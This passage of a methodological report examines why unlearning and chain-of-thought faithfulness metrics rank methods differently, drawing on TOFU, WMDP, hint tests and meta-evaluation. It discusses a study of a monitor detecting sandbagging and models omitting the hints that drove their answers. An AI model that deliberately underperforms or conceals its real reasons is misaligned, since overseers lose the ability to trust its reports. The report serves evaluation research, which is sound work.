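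|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | **0.780** | 0.700 | 0.620 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.715 | **0.725** | 0.735 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.620 | 0.700 | **0.780** |

With 70/30 weights, A scores 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.78. The models, questions and scores are the same in all three columns, but each method ranks first in one of them, so three papers could each report a different best method without making a mistake. B ranks first only if forgetting gets between about 43 and 56 percent of the weight.

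The type of average also affects the ranking. With a plain average of Dorna and colleagues' three scores, SimNPO still ranks first with 0.65, but GradDiff moves from last to second with 0.59, because its 0.97 for memorization makes up for its 0.003 for privacy.

Weights can't change the order of two methods if one of them is at least as good on every score. SimNPO beats both UNDIAL and IdkNLL on all three scores, so any sensible weighting puts it ahead of them. AltPO is ahead of IdkDPO on memorization and level with it on the other two, to two decimal places. For the other 25 of the 28 pairs of methods, which method is better depends on how much the reader cares about each score.

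### Written answers and later training

A ranking can also change when researchers score the same knowledge differently. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and tested the models on WMDP's biology questions. It measured multiple-choice accuracy and also used a separate classifier to decide whether each written answer implied the correct one. The written test was not fully open-ended, because two worked examples steered the model toward writing out one of the four options.

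NPO and RMU score 28 and 27 percent on multiple choice, close to guessing, but their scores for written answers can differ considerably. Fan and colleagues looked at the scores the models give to the letters A to D before choosing one. NPO lowers all four to nearly the same level, so the letters are no longer among the likely next tokens, while RMU leaves them likely and changes their order. When Fan and colleagues asked for a written answer to a question about RNA viruses, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone".

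NPO and related methods generally did best when only forgetting was measured. When Fan and colleagues also counted retained ability, methods like RMU came first, methods that train the model to refuse second, and methods like NPO last. They say multiple-choice tests hide the damage NPO does, which shows up when the model has to follow instructions or work through mathematics problems. But their appendix suggests that multiple-choice tests do show some of the damage, since NPO scored 46 percent on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and RMU scored 60.

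Further training changed the order again. One test trained each model for 100 steps on the forget set, and the other for 250 steps on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics. Among methods without special protection, those like NPO generally resisted training on the forget set better than those like RMU. When the training used unrelated tasks, RMU resisted better than NPO, as measured by multiple choice. A paper that ran only one of these tests could accurately report either method as more robust, depending on which test it ran. Training on the forget set is closer to an attacker using hazardous documents to recover the knowledge, while training on unrelated tasks is closer to a customer who adapts the model for ordinary work and might restore the knowledge by accident.

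Fan and colleagues also attacked the models with adversarial prompts. A method's resistance to these attacks matched its resistance to training on the forget set more closely than its resistance to training on unrelated tasks.

One of Fan and colleagues' results shows how a loss of general ability can look like better unlearning. They compressed the models by storing each weight in 4 bits, which saves memory but loses precision, and tested them on MUSE, a benchmark that includes forgetting a series of books. The figures are scores for answering questions about the material, so a low score is good on the forget set and bad on the retain set:

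| Method | Forget set, full precision | Forget set, 4 bits | Retain set, full precision | Retain set, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 2.1 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 48.8 |
| RMU | 24.4 | 8.2 | 59.6 | 25.8 |

NPO looks much better than RMU before compression and much worse afterwards. But the compressed RMU model also lost more than half of its score on the material it was meant to keep, so it seems to have become worse at answering questions in general. Compression did bring back knowledge that NPO had appeared to remove, which is a real problem for NPO. On WMDP, compression changed neither method's accuracy by more than a point.

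### Reversals by chance

Random variation between training runs could explain some reversals, even if the metrics measure the same construct. In the first OpenUnlearning ranking, SimNPO leads RMU by about 0.01, and the methods in fourth to seventh place are within about 0.01 of one another. The table has no margins of error, and a second training run with a different random seed could easily reorder these methods.

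Small test sets make this worse. Suppose two methods leave a model with true accuracies of 30 and 34 percent on hazardous questions, and a team tests each on 100 questions. If the errors are unrelated, the worse method will appear better about 27 percent of the time. Two teams using the same metric and methods on fresh questions would therefore disagree about which method is better roughly 40 percent of the time. With 1,300 questions, the chance of getting the order wrong falls to between 1 and 2 percent. Giving both methods the same questions also helps, because a hard question lowers both scores.

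Tuning is harder to rule out. Most unlearning methods have settings that control how strongly they push the model away from the forget set, and researchers tend to spend more time tuning the method they invented. Dorna and colleagues tried to prevent this by allowing 27 trials per method, although the settings they list for GradDiff make only 20 trials.

### Comparing methods at equal retained ability

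Much of the trouble comes from methods that stop at different points between forgetting and retaining. One remedy is to bring them to the same point first. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, do this by mixing the model's weights from before and after unlearning:

mixed weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights

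At α = 0 this is the original model, and at α = 1 it is the fully unlearned one. They search for the largest α that keeps about 90 percent of the original score on retained material (95 percent for the smaller of their two models), then compare the methods on the forget set alone. Retraining with different settings could serve the same purpose, but they found that models change too abruptly as the settings vary, and retraining takes far more computation.

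Their score, extraction strength, is 1 minus the share of an answer that a model must see before it completes the rest word for word. If a model can finish a 20-token answer after seeing the first 5 tokens, its extraction strength is 0.75.

Plain gradient ascent shows why the matching matters. Before mixing, its extraction strength was near 0 on the forget set, which looks like a triumph, but it was also near 0 on the retained material, because the method had wrecked the model. NPO forgot less and kept more, so neither was clearly better. These are the forget-set scores for Llama 2 7B after matching, where lower is better:

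| Method | Forgetting 1% of TOFU | Forgetting 5% | Forgetting 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| GradDiff | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

At 5 percent, gradient ascent removes almost nothing when the model has to stay useful, and NPO is far ahead. Wang and colleagues conclude that older methods related to gradient ascent remain competitive if researchers tune them carefully and add a term that protects other knowledge, as GradDiff does. GradDiff does well here and RMU does badly. This reverses the OpenUnlearning ranking that includes privacy but agrees with the one that excludes it, which makes sense because Wang and colleagues don't score resemblance to a retrained reference either.

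Matching removes only one cause of reversals. NPO beats GradDiff at 5 percent but loses to it at 1 and 10 percent. At 1 percent, GradDiff fell from first to fourth of six methods and gradient ascent rose from third to first when Wang and colleagues scored paraphrased answers instead of the original wording. The matching is also approximate. At 10 percent, the methods kept between 85 and 95 percent of the original score on retained material, and gradient ascent had an unfair advantage on the forget set because it kept the least. Dorna and colleagues add that extraction strength doesn't measure privacy or whether the model still writes fluently about the forgotten topics.

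Judging a method by a mixture that it did not produce is also somewhat artificial. A developer who plans to release the unlearned model as it is will care more about that model's own scores. But matched comparisons are much better than unmatched ones for deciding which method achieves more forgetting for a given loss of retained performance, and readers can reasonably distrust a claim of superior forgetting that lacks them.

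### When a failed comparison counts against a method

Suppose a paper reports that method A beats method B, and a later team finds B ahead. The later result counts against A's claimed advantage if the team used the original metric, or one the claim was meant to cover, and if the difference is larger than new questions and new training runs would produce by chance. The team must also have tuned both methods with similar care and compared them at similar levels of retained ability. If B is at least as good under these conditions on every score the original paper reported, no weighting of those scores can put A ahead.

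If a replication uses a different metric and finds method B ahead of method A, reversing the original order, this counts against a general claim that A is better, but not against a narrow claim, such as that A has lower extraction strength when both models keep 90 percent of their other abilities. The replicating team can check whether the new metric caused the reversal by also scoring its own models with the original metric. If B is ahead on that too, the new metric isn't the reason.

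The comparison can also fail to replicate when A's own result does. Suppose A leaves an extraction strength of 0.30 in both studies, while B leaves 0.45 in the first and 0.25 in the second because the second study tuned it properly. A works as well as its inventors reported, but they underestimated B, so people choosing a method should now prefer B.

The same reasoning applies to methods for making chains of thought more faithful. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average relative gain in faithfulness of 37 percent over the strongest competing methods, across three models and four benchmarks. The method trains a model to follow its written reasoning even when somebody has altered it, and then stops the model from looking back at the question while it writes the answer. The paper measures faithfulness with filler tokens, early answering and two tests that replace either the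 reasoning or the question and check whether the answer changes. All four test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, which is very close to what the training teaches.

A hint test could easily rank the methods differently, because a hint can shape a model's reasoning without the model mentioning it. If a later team found CASE no better than competing methods at getting models to acknowledge hints, that would weaken the broader claim that CASE makes reasoning more faithful, but the 37 percent result would stand. Finding no gain after repeating the filler-token and early-answering tests on the same models would count against the method itself.

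## Checking a metric against models whose true state is known

When two metrics rank the same methods differently, a researcher can build a case where the right answer is known in advance and see which metric gives it. This is called meta-evaluation. Weber's critics used the same approach when they calibrated their gravity-wave detectors. To test unlearning metrics, the researcher can use a set of models whose training data they control. Faithfulness metrics are harder to test, because the researcher has to know why a model gave its answer.

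### Sixty models with known training data

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 unlearning metrics with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and TOFU's invented authors. They chose 20 of the 200 authors as the target, which gave them 400 questions, and trained two pools of 30 models:

- Models in the positive pool learned about all 200 authors. For the target authors, ten models studied the original questions and answers, ten a paraphrased version, and ten a set of encyclopedia-style biographies.
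- Models in the negative pool learned the true facts about only the other 180 authors. Ten of them studied nothing else, ten also studied the target questions with wrong answers, and ten also studied biographies of real celebrities.

Each group of ten models covers five learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights), with one copy saved after 5 rounds of training and another after 10 at each rate. This variety makes it harder for a metric to succeed by detecting something superficial, such as familiarity with the question format.

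A good metric should give higher scores to the positive pool. The paper calls this property faithfulness, but here it is called discrimination, to keep it apart from the faithfulness of reasoning. Dorna and colleagues measure it as the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, choose a cut-off and count every model above it as having the knowledge. The share of positive models above the cut-off and the share of negative models above it give one point, and moving the cut-off traces the rest. The area under the curve has a simpler meaning:

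AUC = P(a random positive model scores higher than a random negative one)

with ties counting as half. Suppose three positive models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negative models score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The positive model is ahead in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A perfect metric gets 1, and a coin toss gets 0.5.

ROUGE, which counts shared words, scored 0.79. Two pools of 30 models make 900 pairs, so ROUGE ranked the right model ahead in about 711 of them. It ranks some pairs wrongly because a model can match the wording of an answer and still get the fact wrong. If the true answer is "The author was born in Lisbon", a model that answers "The author was born in Oslo" matches five of the six words.

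### After relearning and quantization

None of those 60 models had gone through unlearning, so they can't show whether a metric misses suppressed knowledge. Dorna and colleagues therefore also examined about 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods. For each metric, they kept the models that had lost at most 20 percent of their utility and whose scores counted as forgetting under the cut-off that best separated the two pools. They then changed these models in two ways and scored them again.

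In the relearning test, they trained each model for one round on the forget set and compared its gain with that of a retrained reference:

R = gain of the reference / gain of the unlearned model, capped at 1

ROUGE scored 0.48, as it would if the reference model's score rose by 0.12 and the unlearned model's by 0.25. On this measure, the unlearned models recovered about twice as fast as the reference, which suggests that they had retained some knowledge despite their low scores.

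Quantization, which here means storing each weight in 4 bits, can't teach a model anything. If a score rises afterwards, the earlier low score was probably misleading. The formula is

Q = score before / score after, capped at 1

ROUGE got 0.93, as if its score had risen only from 0.40 to 0.43, so its verdicts mostly survived. (The paper's text labels "before" and "after" the other way round, but then a rise would count as robustness, which contradicts its own explanation.)

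The relearning score is harder to interpret than the AUC, because nobody knows how much information each unlearned model retained. If the reference goes from 0.40 to 0.60 while an unlearned model goes from 0.20 to 0.60, R is 0.5, which counts against the metric. But the unlearned model ended no higher than the reference, which was never trained on the facts, and part of its gain may have come from recovering the ability to write a normal answer. Fast recovery is still a reasonable warning sign, though a less certain one than a metric's mistake about two models whose training data is known.

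### Extraction strength and the other metrics

Dorna and colleagues combine R and Q into a robustness score with a harmonic mean, then combine that with discrimination in the same way. A metric that always returned 0.5 would be perfectly robust and tell nobody anything, and the harmonic mean penalises it for that. These are eight of the 12 metrics:

| Metric | Discrimination | Relearning | Quantization | Overall |
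|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the original answer | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference, Min-K | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
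| Membership inference, LOSS | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength did best overall. Exact memorization, which came second, is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly given the correct preceding tokens. Extraction strength also came first when Wang, Han and colleagues compared four metrics by a different criterion, the correlation between scores before and after an attack. It separated the pools well even though 20 of the 30 positive models had learned the target facts from paraphrases or biographies, and it might be expected to miss knowledge that a model can only express in different words.

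The truth ratio has the best discrimination. The version used here divides the probability of a correct answer by the combined probability of that answer and a similar wrong one, so a higher value means more knowledge. Both answers have the same style, so knowing how TOFU's answers usually sound doesn't raise a model's score. The ratio's weakness is relearning. Dorna and colleagues don't explain why, but one likely reason is that small changes in the probabilities can change the ratio a lot. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.01 and the wrong one 0.03, the ratio is 0.25. A little training that raises the correct answer to 0.03 doubles the ratio, even though the model might still write neither answer.

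Membership inference metrics do poorly on both tests. They separate the pools so well because models give a higher probability to text they have trained on. But many unlearning methods work by lowering that probability, which may take only a small change to the weights. Rounding the weights to 4 bits can erase such a change. Dorna and colleagues ran the quantization test on models unlearned at a low learning rate, where this effect is strongest. Consistent with this explanation, the two plain probability metrics also did badly on quantization, at 0.60, while the metrics based on which tokens the model ranks first or writes out scored between 0.85 and 0.95. The truth ratio does well too, perhaps because a shift that affects both answers cancels out.

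The order of the top metrics is not firmly established. By a rough calculation, an AUC of 0.92 from pools of 30 models would have a margin of error of about 0.07 either way even if the models were independent, and they aren't, because each pool uses only three sets of training data. The overall order also depends on how much a reader values each property. The probability of a paraphrased answer has the lowest discrimination of the 12 metrics, but it ties for third place because it scores 0.98 on relearning. Dorna and colleagues therefore included it among the four metrics in the memorization score they used to rank unlearning methods.

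All these results come from one small model and one synthetic benchmark. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that TOFU may not reflect how models normally learn and forget, and that properties besides discrimination and robustness may matter.

### Editing a model to fix its reasons

The same approach can test faithfulness metrics if researchers have pairs of explanations and know which is more faithful. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, defined a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the right one:

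D(F) = P(metric F ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

This is much like the AUC, except that it compares two explanations instead of two models. Because Chan and colleagues were studying attributions, which score how much each input word mattered to a prediction, they could use random scores as the unfaithful explanation. Random words would not work as unfaithful written explanations, because any metric could reject gibberish.

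Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edit what a model believes so that the reason for its answer is known. They make one version of a model believe that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. For the first version, a good metric should score this explanation above "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer."

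In the main experiments, the edit is a sentence placed in the prompt that tells the model to accept a new fact. The weights don't change. Zaman and Srivastava also wrote most of the explanations with templates or another model, because the edited models often failed to mention the new fact. They used four kinds of questions: simple facts, analogies, counting the objects in a category, and questions that take several steps of reasoning. Each cell below gives the diagnosticity for Qwen 2.5 7B and then for Gemma 2 9B, where guessing would get 0.5:

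| Test | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Added mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

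No metric was significantly better than guessing for both models on all four kinds of questions, and on multi-step questions none was significantly better for either model. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, scoring above chance (0.5) in all eight of its results, five of them significantly, but never by much. The filler-token test picked the right explanation 82 percent of the time for Qwen on simple facts but only 28 percent of the time for Gemma, which is worse than guessing. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cutting or replacing text gives a model input unlike its usual input, so its answer may change for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

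They also conclude that graded scores work better than yes-or-no scores. On the same simple facts, the filler-token test for Qwen drops from 0.82 to 0.008 when it records only whether the answer changed. But this makes the yes-or-no version look worse than it is, because most pairs tie and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Even two fair coin tosses would score only 0.25 under this formula. If ties counted as half, as in the AUC, the yes-or-no version would probably score close to 0.5, which would make it uninformative rather than nearly always wrong.

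To check that the editing method made little difference, Zaman and Srivastava repeated three sets of questions with MEMIT, a technique that changes the weights. The metrics' results under the two methods correlated at 0.90 to 0.96, which they describe as strong agreement. However, two of the eight results in each comparison come from yes-or-no metrics that score near zero under any editing method, and these inflate the correlation. Without those two, the correlation recalculated from the published figures is about 0.9 for analogies, 0.2 for counting and −0.4 for simple facts. The best result in the table for Qwen, 0.82 for filler tokens, falls to 0.46 with MEMIT, and to 0.48 when the models write their own explanations.

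### Comparing metrics with human labels

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, used ordinary chains of thought and asked people to label them. They collected 1,183 chains from four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts in language-model reasoning worked in three rounds:

1. Each labelled every chain alone as faithful or unfaithful, with a confidence level and, for an unfaithful chain, the reason and the steps responsible.
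2. They discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, and agreed on a more detailed list of eight warning signs, such as skipped steps.
3. They checked each other's labels against this list until they agreed, and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve.

They labelled 389 chains unfaithful, about a third. Shen and colleagues then measured how well 11 detection methods agreed with these labels, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance. These are some of the results:

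| Method | LogiQA, Llama | LogiQA, Qwen | AQuA, Llama | AQuA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Early answering | −0.11 | −0.15 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Added mistakes | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Removing steps | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Answer tracing | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.03 | −0.14 |
| Judge model reading the whole chain | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

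Answer tracing follows how the probability of the final answer changes as the model reasons. A negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce, but not necessarily that a method is systematically wrong. Each question set had at most 100 questions per model, and kappa for random guessing ranged from −0.21 to 0.07 across all models and sets, so most of the negative values here could be noise.

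The judge model agreed with the human annotators best, and Shen and colleagues conclude that judges consistently outperform the alternatives. The agreement may be high because the judge and the annotators did nearly the same job. Both read the text without seeing inside the model, and the judge prompt printed in the paper lists the same two categories of unfaithfulness as the annotators' instructions, which are reasoning invented after the fact and gaps in the argument. A test that removes reasoning steps and checks whether the answer changes measures something else, so its low agreement with the labels may reflect that difference rather than poor measurement.

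The two benchmarks score a test with the same name in opposite ways. Zaman and Srivastava treat a changed answer after paraphrasing as a sign of unfaithfulness, while Shen and colleagues allow the paraphrase to distort the meaning and treat an unchanged answer as the sign of unfaithfulness. Good results for paraphrasing on one benchmark are therefore no reason to expect good results on the other.

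### Whether the right answers are really known

Meta-evaluation assumes that researchers know the right answer for their test cases and that a metric which gets those cases right will also work on ordinary models.

The first premise is strongest for unlearning, because the authors in TOFU are invented. One objection is that a model can be trained on a fact without learning it. A model trained on the biographies for five rounds at the lowest learning rate may have absorbed very little, while a model in the negative pool may guess well because the invented facts follow patterns. Some of ROUGE's apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the labels. Such errors would affect every metric meant to detect usable knowledge, so they lower the scores more than they change their order, but they could favour metrics that pick up faint traces of training.

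Another objection is that ten of the negative models learned false answers. This makes them easier to distinguish from models that learned the correct answers than a model that learned neither would be, at least for a metric like the truth ratio, which compares correct answers with wrong ones. The other 20 negative models don't have this problem, so publishing the AUC separately for each group would show how much it matters.

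For edited models, the first premise depends on whether the edit worked. The Rihanna question can help check this, because a model that ignored the edit would answer yes. Zaman and Srivastava designed the other kinds of questions so that the edit leaves the answer unchanged, so those answers can't show whether it worked. They instead tested the edits by checking whether each model found the supposedly faithful explanation less surprising than the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did on simple facts, but less than half the time on analogies. If the labels for analogies are often wrong, CC-SHAP's apparently good score of 0.94 for Gemma could mean that the metric failed. Zaman and Srivastava accept that their framework depends heavily on the editing method.

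The premise that the true state is known is weakest for human labels, because annotators can't see a model's internal process. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the internal reasoning path is unobservable, but argue that unfaithful reasoning often leaves visible clues that people can learn to recognise. They also point out that their annotators agreed very closely, with kappas between 0.81 and 0.97. But the annotators reached that agreement after discussing the difficult cases and discarding those they couldn't settle. The agreement shows that two people can come to read a text the same way, which they could do even if the clues had nothing to do with the model's reasons.

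In one of their published examples, a model had to say what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it didn't stand for any phrase, and gave the correct answer. The annotators labelled this unfaithful because it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, although the conclusion follows naturally from the etymology. Whether the label is right depends on what produced the answer, and the annotators can't determine that from the text. Labelling an unfaithful chain faithful is the more worrying mistake for safety. If a planted hint had decided the answer and the model had written a fluent argument for it, the annotators would probably have called the chain faithful. These labels are useful for finding visibly bad reasoning, but they are another measure of faithfulness rather than a known answer to check metrics against.

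### From test models to ordinary ones

The second premise is doubtful even when the labels are correct. Dorna and colleagues taught their models the facts through brief fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that such facts can be easier to remove than those from pretraining. More directly, the truth ratio was the best metric for models that had never been through unlearning, but one of the worst at holding up when unlearned models were trained further. For faithfulness, a metric may not even carry over from Qwen to Gemma. The effect of model size also varies by task. When Zaman and Srivastava tested Qwen models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, paraphrasing improved with size on counting questions, from 0.74 to 0.94, but worsened on analogies, from 0.71 to 0.40. Sun concludes that no single metric is sufficient for every task.

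Defenders of meta-evaluation can answer that a metric's failures on test models are better evidence of how it will perform on other models than its successes are. If a metric can't distinguish a small model trained on a set of facts from one that wasn't, anyone who wants to use it on a large model needs another reason to trust it. Dorna and colleagues rightly present their two tests as minimum requirements, and a metric that passes them is worth using provisionally. They also expect researchers to need new, more adversarial test models as metrics improve. The models they have released make it easy to check a new metric against the same cases.

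This resolves much of the experimenters' regress for unlearning. Researchers can know whether a model's training data contained 20 invented biographies without using ROUGE or any other metric, so they don't have to judge a metric by its own results. Collins could still fairly ask whether the test models resemble the ones people care about, but researchers can investigate this by building larger test models and teaching them facts in ways closer to pretraining. The remaining problem is that nobody knows independently how much knowledge is left in an unlearned model.

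For faithfulness, checking a metric still mostly depends on other measures that need checking themselves. Editing a model's beliefs is a promising approach, but researchers need another measure to confirm that the edit changed the model's reasons. Comparing a new metric with an established one is a weaker check. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* tests its metrics on two models by predicting which is more faithful. The metrics have to recover that order without labels for what the models verbalise. All of them distinguish the models, but one, which measures necessity by blocking the model's attention to parts of the text, reverses the predicted order. The paper then adopts gradient-based metrics, which matched the prediction, as its primary measures. With only two models, a metric that ordered them at random would be right half the time, and the metric that disagreed might have correctly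 measured a different part of faithfulness.

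## Deciding whether the phenomenon or the measure changed

To tell whether a score changed because of the models or the scoring, researchers need a bridging comparison, which applies both measures to the same outputs. Young made one with his three detectors but did not extend it to the older study of DeepSeek-R1.

### Splitting a difference in two

A complete bridging comparison has four scores, because there are two sets of data and two measures. "Data" here means the transcripts and everything that shaped them, such as the model version, the questions and the hints. The invented hint study supplies two of the four, 40 and 75 percent. If both teams had kept their transcripts, they could have filled in the other two cells, perhaps like this:

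| | Word list (old measure) | Judge model (new measure) |
|---|---|---|
| First team's transcripts (old data) | 40% | 70% |
| Second team's transcripts (new data) | 55% | 75% |

If S(data, measure) is the score in a cell, the total difference is a change of measure on the new data plus a change of data under the old measure:

S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(new, new) − S(new, old)] + [S(new, old) − S(old, old)]

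With these numbers, 35 = 20 + 15, so the detector accounts for 20 points and the data for 15. But the teams could just as well change the measure on the old data first:

S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(old, new) − S(old, old)] + [S(new, new) − S(old, new)]

Now the 35 points split into 30 from the detector and 5 from the transcripts. Both calculations are correct. They differ because switching detectors adds 30 points on the old transcripts but only 20 on the new ones, perhaps because the newer model uses the listed words more often. The two calculations would agree only if switching detectors added the same amount on both sets. Since it doesn't, the teams should report both splits and say that the detector accounts for 20 to 30 points. Reporting the average of 25 would hide a warning that the word list works better on some models than on others.

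Most teams can fill only one of the missing cells, by running the old detector on their own transcripts. The other cell requires the old transcripts, which may be gone. The old detector may also be unavailable if it was a judge model that its developer has since retired.

### The missing cell for DeepSeek-R1

Chen and colleagues' 39 percent is the score for old data and the old detector. Young's 74.8 percent is the score for new data and a new detector, his Claude judge. Nobody has published the old detector's score on Young's transcripts. If that score is x, then

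74.8 − 39 = (74.8 − x) + (x − 39) = 35.8

The change of detector accounts for the whole gap if the missing score, x, is 39, and the change of data accounts for it if x is 74.8. If x is 60, the detector accounts for 14.8 points and the data for 21. x could also be 85, if the old detector was more lenient than the new one. In that case, changing the detector would have lowered the score by 10.2 points, and changing the data would have raised it by 46.

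Young's pipeline gave a score of 94.8 percent to the same transcripts that his Claude judge scored at 74.8 percent, so changing the detector alone can move the score by 20 points. The 35.8-point gap involves a different pair of detectors, so subtracting 20 points from it would not show how much of the gap is due to the model.

We can't tell how much of the gap came from the detectors and how much from the data, but some of it probably came from the data. For the detectors to explain all of it, Chen and colleagues' judge would have to accept about half as many of these transcripts as Young's Claude judge did. Young's judge already required the hint to be a reason for the answer, and his pattern matcher accepted 91.6 percent. Chen and colleagues' judge could have been that much stricter, but its results would then be far from those of all three of Young's detectors.

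The mix of hints is unlikely to explain the whole difference either. Young left out one of the six hint types that Chen and colleagues used. Even if DeepSeek-R1 never acknowledged that type, and Chen and colleagues weighted all six equally, Young's rates for the other five would bring the overall average to 55.5 percent, still well above 39 percent.

### Why no single correction works

It would be convenient to have a conversion factor between detectors, like the one between miles and kilometres. Young's pipeline scored 12.9 points higher than his Claude judge overall, so a reader might subtract 12.9 from any pipeline score to estimate what the judge would have said. For the five types of hint, that gives:

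| Hint | Pipeline | Pipeline minus 12.9 | Claude judge's actual rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3 | 84.4 | 53.9 | +30.5 |
| Supposed earlier answer | 68.6 | 55.7 | 35.5 | +20.2 |
| Answer key in the metadata | 60.4 | 47.5 | 69.9 | −22.4 |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4 | 75.5 | 79.4 | −3.9 |
| Grading system | 80.6 | 67.7 | 77.7 | −10.0 |

The correction is wrong by more than 20 points in three of the five rows. Multiplying by a single factor does no better, because the right factor is 0.55 for the professor hint and 1.16 for the metadata hint. Any overall correction depends on how many cases each type of hint supplied, which varies between studies.

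A separate correction for each type would still fail across models. The pipeline accepted nearly all the professor transcripts. The Claude judge accepted 78.4 percent of them for OLMo-3.1-32B, so the gap between the two acceptance rates can't exceed 21.6 points. The judge accepted only 24.2 percent for Qwen3.5-27B, so the gap there must be far larger. Researchers can only learn what another detector would have found by running it.

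### A bridging comparison that settled a question

OpenAI has published a case where rescoring the same outputs changed the conclusion. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues return to a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. A second model, the monitor, reads the tested model's chain of thought and tries to detect it. In an earlier paper, the monitor had seemed to get worse at detecting sandbagging late in a training run, as if the tested model were learning to hide its intentions.

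In tests of this kind, researchers sample each problem 30 times with an intervention meant to cause the behaviour and 30 times without it. If the behaviour is no more common with the intervention, the monitor has nothing to detect. The old scoring rule therefore kept only the problems where the measured effect was above zero. But even if an intervention does nothing, the measured effect is above zero about half the time by chance.

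The new rule uses 60 percent of the samples to check whether the effect is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, and the other 40 percent to calculate the monitor's score. By a rough calculation, about one in 40 problems with no real effect would pass the check. Using separate samples matters because a problem that passes by luck has an inflated effect in the samples used for the check, but not in the others.

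When Guan and colleagues applied the new rule to the same training run, fewer than 10 percent of the problems qualified from about step 600 onward, and OpenAI does not report a score below that limit. The apparent decline had come from problems where the model wasn't sandbagging, and the researchers' reading of the samples supported this. The measure was at fault, but the new scores don't show that the monitor would still have caught real sandbagging late in the run, because the model was hardly sandbagging by then.

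### Verdicts on four disputed results

We can't yet tell whether the hint-test result has replicated. Without the missing comparison, the later figure neither refutes the earlier one nor shows that DeepSeek-R1 became more faithful. Running Chen and colleagues' judge on Young's published transcripts would change this verdict. If the result suggested that the figures differ because of the data rather than the judge, someone could test the original version of DeepSeek-R1 with Young's hints to separate the effect of the model version from that of the hint wording.

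The model-size trend needs separate verdicts for small and large models. In the small models that outsiders can test, the apparent unfaithfulness came from the measure, and it disappeared after Bentham and colleagues corrected for the models' habit of favoring certain answer letters. Anthropic could revive this half of the claim by shuffling the answer options for its own small models and finding the same pattern. Large models do rely less on their reasoning, but their greater accuracy may explain the drop. The case for a decline in faithfulness would be much stronger if the drop remained when each model answered questions that were equally hard for it.

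The reproduced 80 percent result successfully replicates a narrow finding. Zaman and Srivastava found, as others had, that models usually leave out the hint that changed their answer. The same chains' better results on other tests don't overturn this, because those tests check whether the reasoning affects the answer, not whether it discloses the hint. They do weaken the broader claim that such reasoning is disconnected from the answer. The judge is the weak point because it missed most of the acknowledgements that people found. If people labelled a larger sample and found acknowledgements in half of the flagged chains, the 80 percent would mostly be a product of the judge's errors.

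In the unlearning case, the lower accuracy replicated, but later recovery tests refuted the claim that the older methods had removed the knowledge. This is the only one of the four cases where a new measure counts directly against the original claim. If the knowledge had been removed, further training on unrelated text wouldn't have brought it back, but that training did. This conclusion would change if a model that had never seen the material gained as much from the same training. For the newer methods that resist recovery, we can say only that nobody has recovered the knowledge yet.

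### Hosted models and released weights

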